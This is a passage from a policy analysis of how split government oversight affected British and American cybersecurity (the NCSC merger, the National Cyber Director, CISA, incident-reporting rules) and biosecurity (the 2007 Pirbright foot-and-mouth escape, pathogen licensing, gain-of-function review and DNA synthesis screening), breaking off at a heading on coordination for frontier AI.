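*Organising a Government for Cyber* (Hannigan, 2019) describes the old arrangement as GCHQ's director at the time saw it. Some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cybersecurity. Many gave advice, but few of their advisers had deep technical skills, and when a large attack came it was unclear which body would handle it. Only two bodies recruited and kept real experts: CESG, the information security arm of GCHQ, and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a part of the domestic security service MI5 that had a small cyber team.

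*Protecting information across government* (2016), a report by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, counted at least 12 central teams or organisations with a role in protecting information. None of the departments the auditors interviewed understood who did what. Departments often treated advisory guidance from CESG and CPNI as compulsory. The board most closely identified with information security had not met for almost two years.

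The same audit shows that the merger's effect is hard to measure because Britain had no reliable baseline. The 17 largest departments recorded 8,995 data incidents in 2014–15. The tax authority accounted for more than 6,000 of them and five departments reported none, a difference that probably reflects record-keeping more than security.

### Why the centre went inside GCHQ

In November 2015 the finance minister promised to deal with the "alphabet soup of agencies" and give businesses one place to go for help (Osborne, 2015, *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security*). The governor of the Bank of England had complained to him that companies were getting advice from too many parts of government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started work in October 2016, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, combined its own security units at about the same time.

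| Central bodies in April 2016 | What the reforms did with them |
|---|---|
| CESG, the Centre for Cyber Assessment, and two emergency response teams (CERT-UK and GovCertUK) | Merged them into the NCSC |
| CPNI | Moved its cyber staff to the NCSC |
| Three Cabinet Office security units | Combined them into one directorate |
| GCHQ | Made it the NCSC's parent |
| The digital service, the purchasing agency and the counter-eavesdropping authority | Left them outside the merger |

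The dozen bodies thus became about six, if the NCSC counts as part of GCHQ.

Many departments had wanted a looser arrangement, with the existing teams in one building under a coordinator, as Australia had then, so that each department would keep control of its own area. According to Hannigan, ministers went further because GCHQ had the expertise and the secret data, and their questions during an incident tended to end up with its staff anyway. He adds that foreign intelligence agencies would share information more readily with an intelligence agency than with a new civil service body.

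GCHQ also had doubts, because many of its staff regarded a posting to CESG as a step down and a public role was uncomfortable for such a secretive organisation. Hannigan says that Andrew Parker, the head of MI5, won over the other departments by deciding to hand over his own cyber staff. Hannigan is defending a decision he helped to make, but the transfer did happen, and it is a clear exception to the rule that agencies resist giving up staff or authority. The police worked closely with the centre but stayed outside the new chain of command because British policing is independent of ministers.

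### Advice without orders

The NCSC leads the response to major incidents, assesses threats and publishes guidance, but it can't order a company or a government department to fix anything. HM Government's *Prospectus Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016) states that the owners of networks "remain responsible for managing the risks to their organisations". Hannigan and his colleagues resisted proposals to make the centre a regulator because they thought companies would tell a regulator less. The centre advises bodies that can issue fines, such as the data protection regulator. Unlike the NCSC, CISA can issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies.

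In May 2017, a ransomware attack called WannaCry showed the weakness of relying on advice. It locked computers in English hospitals, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The health service's digital agency had sent hospitals critical alerts in March and April, urging them to install the update that would have protected them. Later that year, auditors found that the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had installed it. Merging the central experts could not have prevented this failure, because hospitals had already received the warning and nobody had made sure they acted on it.

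### What later audits found

The National Audit Office examined the issue again in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025). It judged that coordination had improved, but that some departments still did not understand how far the NCSC or the Cabinet Office's security group was responsible for resilience and for managing incidents. In 2023 the government had set up a joint coordination centre for the NCSC, the security group and the office in charge of digital policy. Ministers then moved the digital office to the science ministry, so it and the security group now had to work across a departmental boundary.

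Until April 2023, departments mostly assessed their own defences. A new scheme then brought in independent reviewers, who examined 58 critical IT systems. They found basic weaknesses across departments, including poor records of equipment and poor monitoring for intruders. Departments also reported at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024. They rated 63 of these as high risk and had no fully funded plan to repair 120.

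Shortages of money and staff explain much of this. One in three central government cyber posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, and some departments had cut their security programmes to pay for other priorities. Fragmentation also contributed, because some departments were reluctant to tell others about their own incidents. Think Digital Partners' *Government defences outpaced by hostile states and criminals report* (2025) recounts that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also thought departments had underestimated the threat, partly because the Cabinet Office had only recently given them a clear picture of it. The committee wanted to know what "levers and instruments" the centre of government would use to change this, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*.

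The UK government responded in January 2026 with the *Government Cyber Action Plan*, which sets mandatory requirements for departments and creates a Government Cyber Unit with over £210 million of central funding. A senior official working on the plan told a parliamentary committee that departments and the wider public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

It is too early to say whether the plan is working, but two parliamentary committees are not satisfied. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that the government was not meeting the standards of information security needed to win public trust. In November a House of Lords committee said the government seemed "complacent" about attacks by hostile states (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee also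 wanted ministers to extend cybersecurity regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. A bill to strengthen these rules had been in development for more than five years and was still before Parliament.

### The US National Cyber Director

In May 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator. GAO reported in September 2020 that it was no longer clear which official was ultimately responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. The plan for the strategy listed 191 activities but did not identify the resources needed for 160 of them. GAO suggested that Congress create a leadership post in the White House.

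Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in the annual defence act of January 2021. The director advises the president, writes the national strategy and monitors how agencies carry it out. The director also reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises whether they fit the strategy, but cannot move money between agencies. The act leaves every agency head's authority intact and gives the director no power to direct criminal investigations, military operations or intelligence work. The office may have up to 75 staff. It received its first real budget, $21 million, in November 2021, several months after the first director took office.

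The post of US National Cyber Director had no Senate-confirmed holder for most of 2023 and again in the first half of 2025. That is a serious handicap for an office that has to rely on persuasion and closeness to the president.

GAO's reviews since then have been lukewarm. ExecutiveGov's *ONCD Needs Performance Metrics, Cost Estimates for National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation* reported that the office's 2023 strategy fully met four of the six characteristics GAO looks for but lacked cost estimates and measures of results. The office agreed to develop such measures, and in August 2025 its officials told GAO that they expected to finish them with the 2026 update of the strategy's implementation plan. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) listed three high-priority recommendations to the office. GAO had also proposed in 2024 that the office lead preparations for quantum computers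 that could break encryption, and it had to repeat the proposal to Congress in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025).

The most recent assessment, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), found "limited progress" in the office's work to make federal cybersecurity rules consistent. It noted that implementation plans for the new national strategy of March 2026 could help identify clear lead agencies and responsibilities. Six years after GAO complained of unclear leadership, the country had a cyber director, but leadership was still partly unclear.

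One reason is that many of the rules belong to independent regulators, which do not have to follow the director's lead. In 2024 an official from the office asked Congress for help in getting them to take part, and senators introduced a bill to do this, but Congress did not pass it that session. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, suggests that AI may show whether the office has the tools to solve the coordination problem Congress created it to address. Its legal tools are weak. A determined president could make up for that within the executive branch, but has less control over independent regulators.

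### CISA's decline and the end of the review board

The director's office is too small to do operational work, so it depends on agencies such as CISA. CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 over the course of 2025, after the Trump administration encouraged resignations, cut programmes and moved people to other work. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also closed the advisory council through which officials and infrastructure companies had discussed threats in confidence.

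Some of this may be temporary. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was about to recruit again and was setting up a new structure for working with industry. New recruits will still need time to rebuild contacts with companies.

The cuts show a risk in the usual remedy for fragmentation, which is to make one agency the hub for warnings. Staff cuts at that agency then weaken the whole network, including the parts run by agencies that lost no staff.

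The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, was meant to explain major failures after they happened. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, modelling it loosely on the board that investigates air crashes. Its members were senior officials from several agencies and experts from private companies, so it could combine evidence that no single agency held. Although it could not compel testimony, it concluded in 2024 that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable, and it blamed a series of errors by the company. The State Department had detected the intruders partly because it paid extra for detailed activity logs, which other customers did not have.

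The Department of Homeland Security cut short the board's Salt Typhoon inquiry as part of a general closure of its advisory committees. Critics had reasonably objected that some members worked for competitors of the firms under investigation, but the department could have changed the membership and kept the board. Without such a board, it is harder to find out whether a breach happened because agencies failed to share a warning.

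### One attack, several reports

Incident reporting offers a more measurable test of coordination. In September 2023 a federal council counted 45 requirements in force, across 22 agencies, for companies to report cyber incidents to the federal government. The definitions, forms and deadlines varied. If criminals attacked a bank listed on the stock exchange, for example, it might owe these reports:

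| Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Its federal banking regulator | 36 hours after deciding that the incident is serious enough | In force |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes the report public | Four business days after deciding that the incident matters to investors | In force |
| CISA, for the incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it occurred | Awaiting the final rule |
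| CISA, for any ransom | 24 hours after paying | Awaiting the final rule |

The last two come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. The attack on Colonial Pipeline had shown how much the government relied on companies volunteering information. Under CIRCIA, companies in critical industries must report incidents to CISA, and other federal agencies that receive incident reports must pass them to CISA within 24 hours. Regulators may not punish a company using information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. This partly addresses Hannigan's worry that companies will not confide in a body with legal power.

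CIRCIA makes CISA a common destination for reports but leaves in place existing requirements to report to other agencies. A company can skip the report to CISA if it must already send a substantially similar one to another federal agency on a similar timetable, and that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA. Whether companies file fewer reports therefore depends on how many agencies sign agreements and how closely their rules match CISA's.

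None of this applies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. That version was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies now have to report incidents to CISA, but TSA directives have also required pipeline operators to do so since 2021.

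Fragmentation probably caused some of the delay. Many comments on the proposal asked for closer alignment with other agencies' rules, but many asked for a narrower scope and less work for companies, and those requests would have been contentious even with only one agency involved. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions scheduling problems from a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Outsiders cannot check his claim until the White House releases the text.

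There is no sign that the number of separate reports has fallen since 2023. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes a forthcoming rule on sensitive government data that will require federal contractors to report breaches within 72 hours. In July 2026 GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, and 80 of the regulations had reporting requirements that might duplicate others. The total is not directly comparable with the 45 requirements of 2023, because GAO counted every kind of cybersecurity regulation, including those that require companies to submit security plans. GAO noted that CISA's proposed rule might duplicate one or more of 15 existing rules on incident reporting for financial companies. The common channel could easily add a report for many companies in its first months, before it removes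 any.

### Have there been fewer breaches?

There is good evidence that Britain's reforms made its cyber security better organised, since the merger reduced the number of central bodies and made it clear who leads the response to major incidents. The evidence is weaker for the United States, which has gained a coordinator and a strategy but has not simplified reporting. Neither country has good evidence that its reforms led to fewer or smaller breaches.

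The NCSC's caseload may look like such evidence:

| Period | Incidents the NCSC managed | Of which "nationally significant" |
|---|---|---|
| First year | About 600 | – |
| September 2020 to August 2021 | 777 | – |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 429 | 204 |

The total fell by almost half after 2021, while the number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in the latest year. Neither figure measures how many breaches occurred, because the centre manages only incidents it knows about and considers serious enough. The National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025) notes that the NCSC had not published a unified statistical analysis of threats to the public sector.

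The British government's annual survey of businesses covers many more organisations. In 2017, 46% of them had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, and in 2025, 43% had. The survey's questions changed between those years, most of the incidents were phishing messages, and companies with better monitoring notice more attacks. These figures make it hard to claim that the centre was a large success, but they do not prove that it failed, since attackers improved over the same period and results might have been worse without it.

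Even a clear fall would not have shown that the merger caused it, because Osborne announced the centre alongside plans to almost double investment in cyber defence, to £1.9 billion over five years. His best example of a measured benefit was a tax authority project that flagged known malicious addresses to the authority's website. He said it had cost £1 million and prevented £40 million of fraud. This suggests that a specific technical defence can be excellent value, but the project came before the merger and needed no new organisation.

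The United States has less data on breaches, because most companies do not have to report them to CISA. CIRCIA should eventually produce a national count for critical industries. The figures will probably rise at first because more companies are reporting, so it may take several years before a fall could indicate better security.

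## What did split oversight do in biosecurity, and what repaired it?

Laboratory escapes are much rarer than data breaches but easier to trace, because the genetic sequence of an escaped virus can help identify the stocks it came from. Biosecurity here means preventing both the accidental release of dangerous organisms and their deliberate misuse. Governments commonly divide that work by what an organism infects or who pays for the research.

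### The drains at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007 British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The virus is harmless to nearly all people but spreads quickly among livestock, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost the country about £8 billion. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) found that the strain was probably not circulating in nature. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, and Merial, a vaccine company, had both been using the strain at Pirbright, a few miles from the farm, where they shared a drain.

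The institute handled small amounts of virus, while Merial had just grown 12,000 litres of it. Merial treated its waste with citric acid, which does not reliably kill all the virus, then pumped it through the shared pipes to a plant where the institute treated it again with caustic soda. Spratt's group estimated that even if the acid had destroyed 99.99% of the virus, about a billion infectious units could still have entered the pipes. A survey after the outbreak found misaligned joints, tree roots and corrosion in the pipes. Heavy rain on 20 July may have brought virus to the surface, and lorries carrying soil from building work on the site used the lane beside the farm. Spratt thought this was the most likely route, but nobody had found the virus in the soil, and investigators could not tell from the sequences which organisation it came from.

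The institute, Merial, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) and the research council that owned the site all knew the state of the pipes and had exchanged letters about replacing them since 2003. They made slow progress because of the cost, disagreement over how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and plans to rebuild the whole site. After four years, they still had not settled who would pay. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that the four bodies could talk to each other.

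Knowledge of the danger was also uneven. Merial's site director thought live virus was very likely entering the pipe, but the biological safety officer at the institute, which ran the treatment plant, did not know this. Defra's inspectors concentrated on Merial's waste and left the production process to the Veterinary Medicines Directorate. The two inspectorates did not exchange reports, even though the directorate was part of Defra.

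### A regulator that was also a customer

Defra licensed the institute, inspected it and bought its research. Spratt put Defra's share of the work at Pirbright at about 65%. Iain Anderson's inquiry into the outbreak, published as the UK Government's *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*, put Defra's share of the institute's expected income there for 2007–08 at 43%. On either figure, Defra was the largest customer. *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) concluded that Defra had a compelling interest in keeping the laboratory open, whatever problems arose with its licence.

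Defra also had few ways to put pressure on a laboratory short of closing it. It could withdraw a licence, but only local trading standards officers could prosecute a breach, and as far as Callaghan knew they never had. Because Defra had concerns about Pirbright, it issued licences for shorter periods. When Merial asked in 2004 about replacing part of the drainage, a Defra official replied that judging the specification was "outwith my competence".

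The people with that competence worked at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which had a unit of 15 specialist inspectors for laboratories that handled human pathogens. HSE did not regulate biosecurity at Pirbright because foot-and-mouth is an animal disease. Defra had one senior vet to inspect England's ten laboratories in the highest-risk category for animal pathogens.

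Pirbright therefore meets the tests for blaming split oversight fairly well. Defra had both the warning and the power to act. Anderson found that its regulator knew live virus was probably reaching the drains but trusted the final treatment, and that the department accepted this as a "tacit risk" without formally referring it upwards. Because human and animal pathogens were regulated separately at the time, the power to act and most of the expertise were in different bodies. Callaghan concluded that an independent regulator with the right knowledge would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked.

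That comparison holds despite HSE's larger budget, because the two regulators' spending differed much less per laboratory than in total. HSE's unit cost about £1.5 million a year, or no more than £3,600 for each of its 425 higher-containment facilities. Defra spent only about £100,000 a year, or about £2,700 for each licensed laboratory in England. HSE's advantage seems to have come largely from having enough laboratories to justify a specialist team.

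A Defra official rejected the charge, telling the Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee, for its *Sixth Report* in 2008, that the regulatory system was not responsible for the release and that biosecurity was the job of the site's management. Managers were responsible for their own waste, but the regulator's job was to check that they dealt with it safely, and Defra's routine inspections did not test any of the equipment. The harder objection to blaming fragmentation is that Defra's conflict of interest came from joining roles that should have been separate, so a merged agency that both bought the research and regulated it would have had the same conflict.

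### What the Callaghan review changed

Callaghan wanted HSE to regulate human and animal pathogens under a single legal framework, which he hoped would be in place by the end of 2008. He also wanted organisations sharing a site to have a legal duty to cooperate, and one identifiable "controlling mind" to answer for biosecurity across the whole site. The government accepted his recommendations.

An incident in November 2007 had already shown why the duty to cooperate mattered. Merial got its licence back on 6 November, after HSE helped Defra set the conditions. About two weeks later, a faulty valve let live virus into the shared drainage system, which this time contained it. The licence required Merial and the institute to have an agreement on sharing information, but they had not made one. The institute told Anderson's inquiry that it had not known Merial was producing vaccine again.

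HSE took over inspection and enforcement on 28 April 2008. It already regulated all but a few of the laboratories for other purposes, which limited the disruption. But it lacked vets, and the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee urged the government to pay for the extra expertise.

The single legal framework was never introduced. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* attributes this to the rules being made under different acts, one on workplace safety and one on animal health, and to the powers of the Scottish and Welsh governments. Instead, since April 2015 HSE has also issued the licences, so laboratories deal with one regulator, though still under several laws. HSE does this as an agent for Defra and the two devolved governments, which still make the policy (HSE, *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*).

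The change of inspector seems to have made enforcement tougher. HSE issued two improvement notices to the Institute for Animal Health, one after waste liquid leaked from an incinerator, according to a statement by the institute and the BBSRC. In 2014 HSE brought the first prosecution under the animal pathogens order. 6 Pump Court's *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (2014), an account by the prosecuting barrister's chambers, explains that staff had twice overridden the ventilation controls because the airflow would have spoiled their experiments. Although no virus escaped, the court ordered the institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, to pay over £72,000 in fines and costs.

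It is harder to tell whether the laboratories became safer. Investigators had linked only one earlier Surrey outbreak, in 1960, to Pirbright, so the lack of another since 2007 would not be surprising even if nothing had improved. The reform also did not settle the argument about funding. FarmingUK reported that Defra later withdrew about £60 million it had promised towards rebuilding the site.

### Canada's single licence

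Canada repaired a different weakness. Its federal controls on human pathogens used to apply mainly to imports, so a laboratory that got its samples from another Canadian laboratory could largely escape them. Parliament passed the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, and its main provisions took effect in December 2015. Almost anyone who works with human pathogens above the lowest risk group now needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, including private companies and universities, regardless of who funds them. Inspectors can enter a laboratory and order it to stop work.

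Most of the improvement came from extending the law to activities it had not covered. Canada still splits oversight between two agencies, with the Canadian Food Inspection Agency controlling foreign animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth. But the two agencies publish a joint biosafety standard, so Canada has something close to the common containment rules that Callaghan wanted, without having put them in a single act.

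The licensing law also requires laboratories to report accidental exposures, which gives Canada a national count that the United States lacks for most pathogens. The count does not show what the accident rate would have been without the law, since nobody collected comparable figures before the law took effect.

The Canadian arrangement still has one of Britain's old problems, because the Public Health Agency both regulates laboratories and runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg. The agency removed two scientists from that laboratory in 2019 and dismissed them in 2021, after security investigators concluded that they had concealed ties to Chinese institutions. No published evidence shows that the agency's double role delayed the discovery of those ties, but an outside regulator would have had less reason to worry about embarrassing the laboratory.

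### Laboratories that nobody counts

The United States strictly regulates the most dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program. Any laboratory, public or private, that holds a listed organism or toxin must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, handles threats to people, and the Agriculture Department handles threats to animals and plants. Some organisms are on both departments' lists, and a laboratory that holds only those can register with either department. The full list contained 66 agents and toxins in March 2017, and The Scientist reported later that year that the programme oversaw 276 laboratories.

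Laboratories can do dangerous work with organisms that are not on the list. In 2007 GAO asked 12 federal agencies who kept track of all high-containment laboratories, the two most secure of the four standard levels. No agency had the job, and "consequently, no agency is responsible for determining the risks" of their rapid increase, according to The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps*. GAO proposed in 2009 that the national security adviser name a single entity to assess how many such laboratories the country needed and what risks they posed together. White House staff considered the idea but decided against a single overseer, CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* reports. GAO raised the matter again in 2013, and in July 2014 it called oversight fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

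With better coordination, the agencies could have answered part of GAO's question by combining their lists of the laboratories they ran, funded or inspected. But a private laboratory with no listed organisms and no federal grant might not have appeared on any of these lists. A complete count would have required a law like Canada's.

Two incidents in the summer of 2014 drew attention to GAO's complaint, though neither is good evidence for it. In June, the CDC found that one of its laboratories had sent other CDC laboratories anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, but none fell ill. The CDC both regulated anthrax and was a leading authority on it, and the mistake and the missing safeguards were its own. Merging the CDC with other agencies would not have made its method for killing the bacteria more reliable.

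In July, workers found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a laboratory storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The laboratory belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, which had taken it over from NIH in 1972, apparently without a full inventory. The handover probably helped the vials go unnoticed. But nobody in either agency seems to have known they were there, so neither could have warned the other. A rule requiring every laboratory to check its old freezers would have been more useful than merging the agencies.

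Further mistakes came to light, including an Army laboratory's shipments of live anthrax, which had gone on for years when they were discovered in 2015. GAO found in 2016 that the CDC, the Defense Department and the Army had left some deadlines out of their plans to track safety improvements. A later GAO audit, *High-Containment Laboratories*, criticised the select-agent programme for letting some agencies oversee their own laboratories. Having two departments in charge could help here, because each can inspect the other's laboratories, whereas a single regulator inside the CDC would have no counterpart to inspect the CDC's own.

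### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced building rules for the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, freezers and mice. Newsweek reports that the building held thousands of vials of potentially dangerous or unknown substances, some labelled "HIV" and "Ebola". The company using the building sold medical test kits and had no licence to operate there.

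The House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China, investigated what happened next. Local officials told the committee that they had tried for months to get help from the CDC, whose staff at first would not talk to them. They also said that the FBI had closed its inquiry after deciding that the site contained no weapons of mass destruction. The CDC sent a team after Representative Jim Costa intervened. Going mainly by the labels, the team found no select agents, and it declined to test the samples. Han, in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes the committee's complaint that this refusal made it "impossible" to assess the danger fully.

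The city had to clear the building itself, under a court order and with instructions from the CDC. According to the committee, local officials then found a freezer labelled "Ebola" that the CDC's search had missed, and the CDC still saw no need to test the contents before destroying them. The CDC strongly disputed the committee's criticism. A spokesman quoted in California Insider's *Outrage Grows Over CDC Inaction on Chinese Biolab in California* said the agency had no regulatory or investigative authority over the building.

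If none of the organisms was on the select-agent list, he was largely right. No general federal law required a privately funded laboratory to have a licence for other pathogens, so the problem at Reedley was mainly a gap in the law. Under Canada's act, the operator would have needed a licence, and one identifiable agency could have seized the samples. The operator might still have ignored the law, so finding the laboratory could have depended on someone noticing the hose in either country.

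The months of telephone calls, by contrast, did result from unclear responsibility. Reedley had a warning it could not interpret, and the agencies that could interpret it had no duty to come. A federal office assigned to answer such calls could have shortened the delay, even without new powers over laboratories. The CDC's refusal to test fits neither explanation well, because the agency had the expertise and was already in the building. Its decision to rely on labels was a judgment about risk that critics reasonably thought was poor.

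### Review by whoever pays

Some experiments, often called gain-of-function research, deliberately or accidentally make an organism more dangerous, for instance by helping a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Researchers do this work to learn which natural changes to look out for, and critics fear that an altered virus will escape. In the United States, oversight of this research has mostly depended on who funds it. From 2017, a health department committee reviewed proposals that might create a pandemic pathogen, but only if the department was considering funding them and the funding agency, usually NIH, referred them to the committee. NIH referred only three or four projects in the first five years.

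The number may be low because few scientists proposed such work or because NIH read the criteria narrowly. NIH had a reason to read them narrowly, since each referral delayed a project that its own reviewers liked. Outsiders had little way to check, because the committee worked in private. A company doing the same experiment with its own money faced no such review.

The Biden administration adopted a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and suspended work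 that might fall into that category. The deadline passed in September 2025 with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Fragmentation does not obviously explain the delay, because the order had named one lead office. Many agencies fund biology and had to be consulted, but the White House has not published an explanation for the delay.

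The new policy, set out by the United States Government (2026), changes both what is reviewed and who reviews it. Earlier rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The new one applies to work with any biological agent that could produce one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to an approach based on risk. The process has these steps:

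1. The lead scientist states in writing whether a proposal is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and the scientist's institution certifies the statement.
2. If it might, the scientist and a review panel at the institution assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work from crossing the line.
3. A single independent body, serving all federal funders, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
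4. The funding agency decides. It may not fund anything that meets the full definition.

A single reviewing body should repair the fragmentation by stopping agencies from applying different standards. Each year, the body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no danger, a check the 2017 system lacked. One remaining weakness is that the funding agencies set up the body themselves and may reject its advice. Another is that scientists make the first judgment about their own work, though one who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

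The policy still binds only institutions that receive federal funds for life sciences. They must report risky projects even when others pay for them, while institutions without such funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute. The ban also mostly excludes purely computational work, such as using software to design new organisms, until somebody proposes to make one. The White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

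Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. The suspension from May 2025 stays in force until they have done so and the review system exists. If the agencies' guidance differs, it could bring back some of the inconsistency that the single reviewer is supposed to remove.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist can order a specific piece of DNA from a company that builds it from chemical components. Someone could therefore try to assemble a dangerous virus without getting a sample from a laboratory. To prevent this, a company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

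American screening was voluntary at first. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from government guidance in 2010 to a revision in 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI then led to a framework that required researchers with federal life sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), confirms that the framework was a condition of funding. Buyers without federal grants could still use suppliers that did not screen.

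Trump's order of May 2025 also gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the office whether it had done so. In September, the health department was still promising the new version on its website.

This is another delay within one office. It leaves a weakness that is partly a coordination problem, because a customer could order harmless-looking fragments of a virus from several companies, none of which would see enough to recognise the virus. Sharing information on suspicious orders would help, much as pooling the four agencies' signals did in the earlier example, but it would not catch orders placed with a company that refused to take part.

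The advocacy group ARI urged Congress in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to give clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis beyond federally funded settings. A bill by Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar would do this by directing the commerce secretary to make suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The senators introduced it in January 2026, and that spring AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action.

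The difference that federal money makes is easiest to see side by side:

| Activity in the United States | With federal life sciences funding | With no federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a listed select agent | Binding rules | The same binding rules |
| Keeping other dangerous pathogens | Conditions attached to grants | No general federal licence |
| Experiments that could make an organism more dangerous | The July 2026 policy | Encouragement, unless select-agent rules apply |
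| Buying synthetic DNA | The 2024 framework, awaiting replacement | No general duty to use a supplier that screens |

Rearranging agencies would not fill the last column. Legis1 (2026), summarising a July Congressional Research Service report, describes the same gap in the law, where no single federal statute enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond the select-agent programme.

### A committee without a way to decide

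American governments have repeatedly tried to put somebody in charge of biological threats as a whole. In September 2018 the Trump administration published a national biodefence strategy and created a steering committee of department heads, chaired by the health secretary. The committee was to cover natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together, and to compare the departments' spending on each.

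GAO examined the arrangement in February 2020 and approved of bringing the departments together, but it found no clear process for making joint decisions and no agreement on who would enforce them. If the committee had concluded that the country had too many vaccine projects and too little disease surveillance on farms, the Defense Department would have had to give up money to the Agriculture Department. The health secretary could not order this, and the committee had not settled who could, so it would have been easier for the committee to identify the problem than to fix it.

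Meanwhile, the White House had lost an office that might have pressed for such decisions. President Obama's National Security Council had set up a directorate for global health security after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but in 2018 the council's new leadership merged it into one that also dealt with weapons proliferation. Former officials blamed the merger for the slow response to Covid-19 in early 2020, while its defenders pointed out that many of the specialists had stayed.

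The evidence for the critics' argument is fairly weak. The president's health secretary and national security adviser both briefed him about the virus in January 2020, so the warning did reach him. The clearest early failure was in testing. The CDC sent public laboratories a faulty test in February, and the Food and Drug Administration's rules kept most other laboratories from using their own until the end of the month. Both agencies belonged to the health department, whose secretary also chaired the biodefence committee. A White House office might have noticed the problem sooner and pressed the two agencies to fix it. But the country was also relying on a single test from a single supplier, the lack of redundancy that Landau warned about.

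President Biden restored the directorate in 2021. His 2022 biodefence strategy moved coordination from the health department to the national security adviser, who is closer to the president and has no departmental budget to defend. In December 2022 Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House by statute, so that the next president could not dissolve it as easily as the directorate had been dissolved. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general and military doctor.

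In 2025 the second Trump administration left the pandemic office without a director and with almost no staff. Gerald Parker, who led the National Security Council's separate work on biosecurity, left his post that July. The law that created the office remained in force and kept it in existence, but could not make a president appoint people to it or listen to them.

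## Which coordination structures closed gaps, and would they work for frontier AI?
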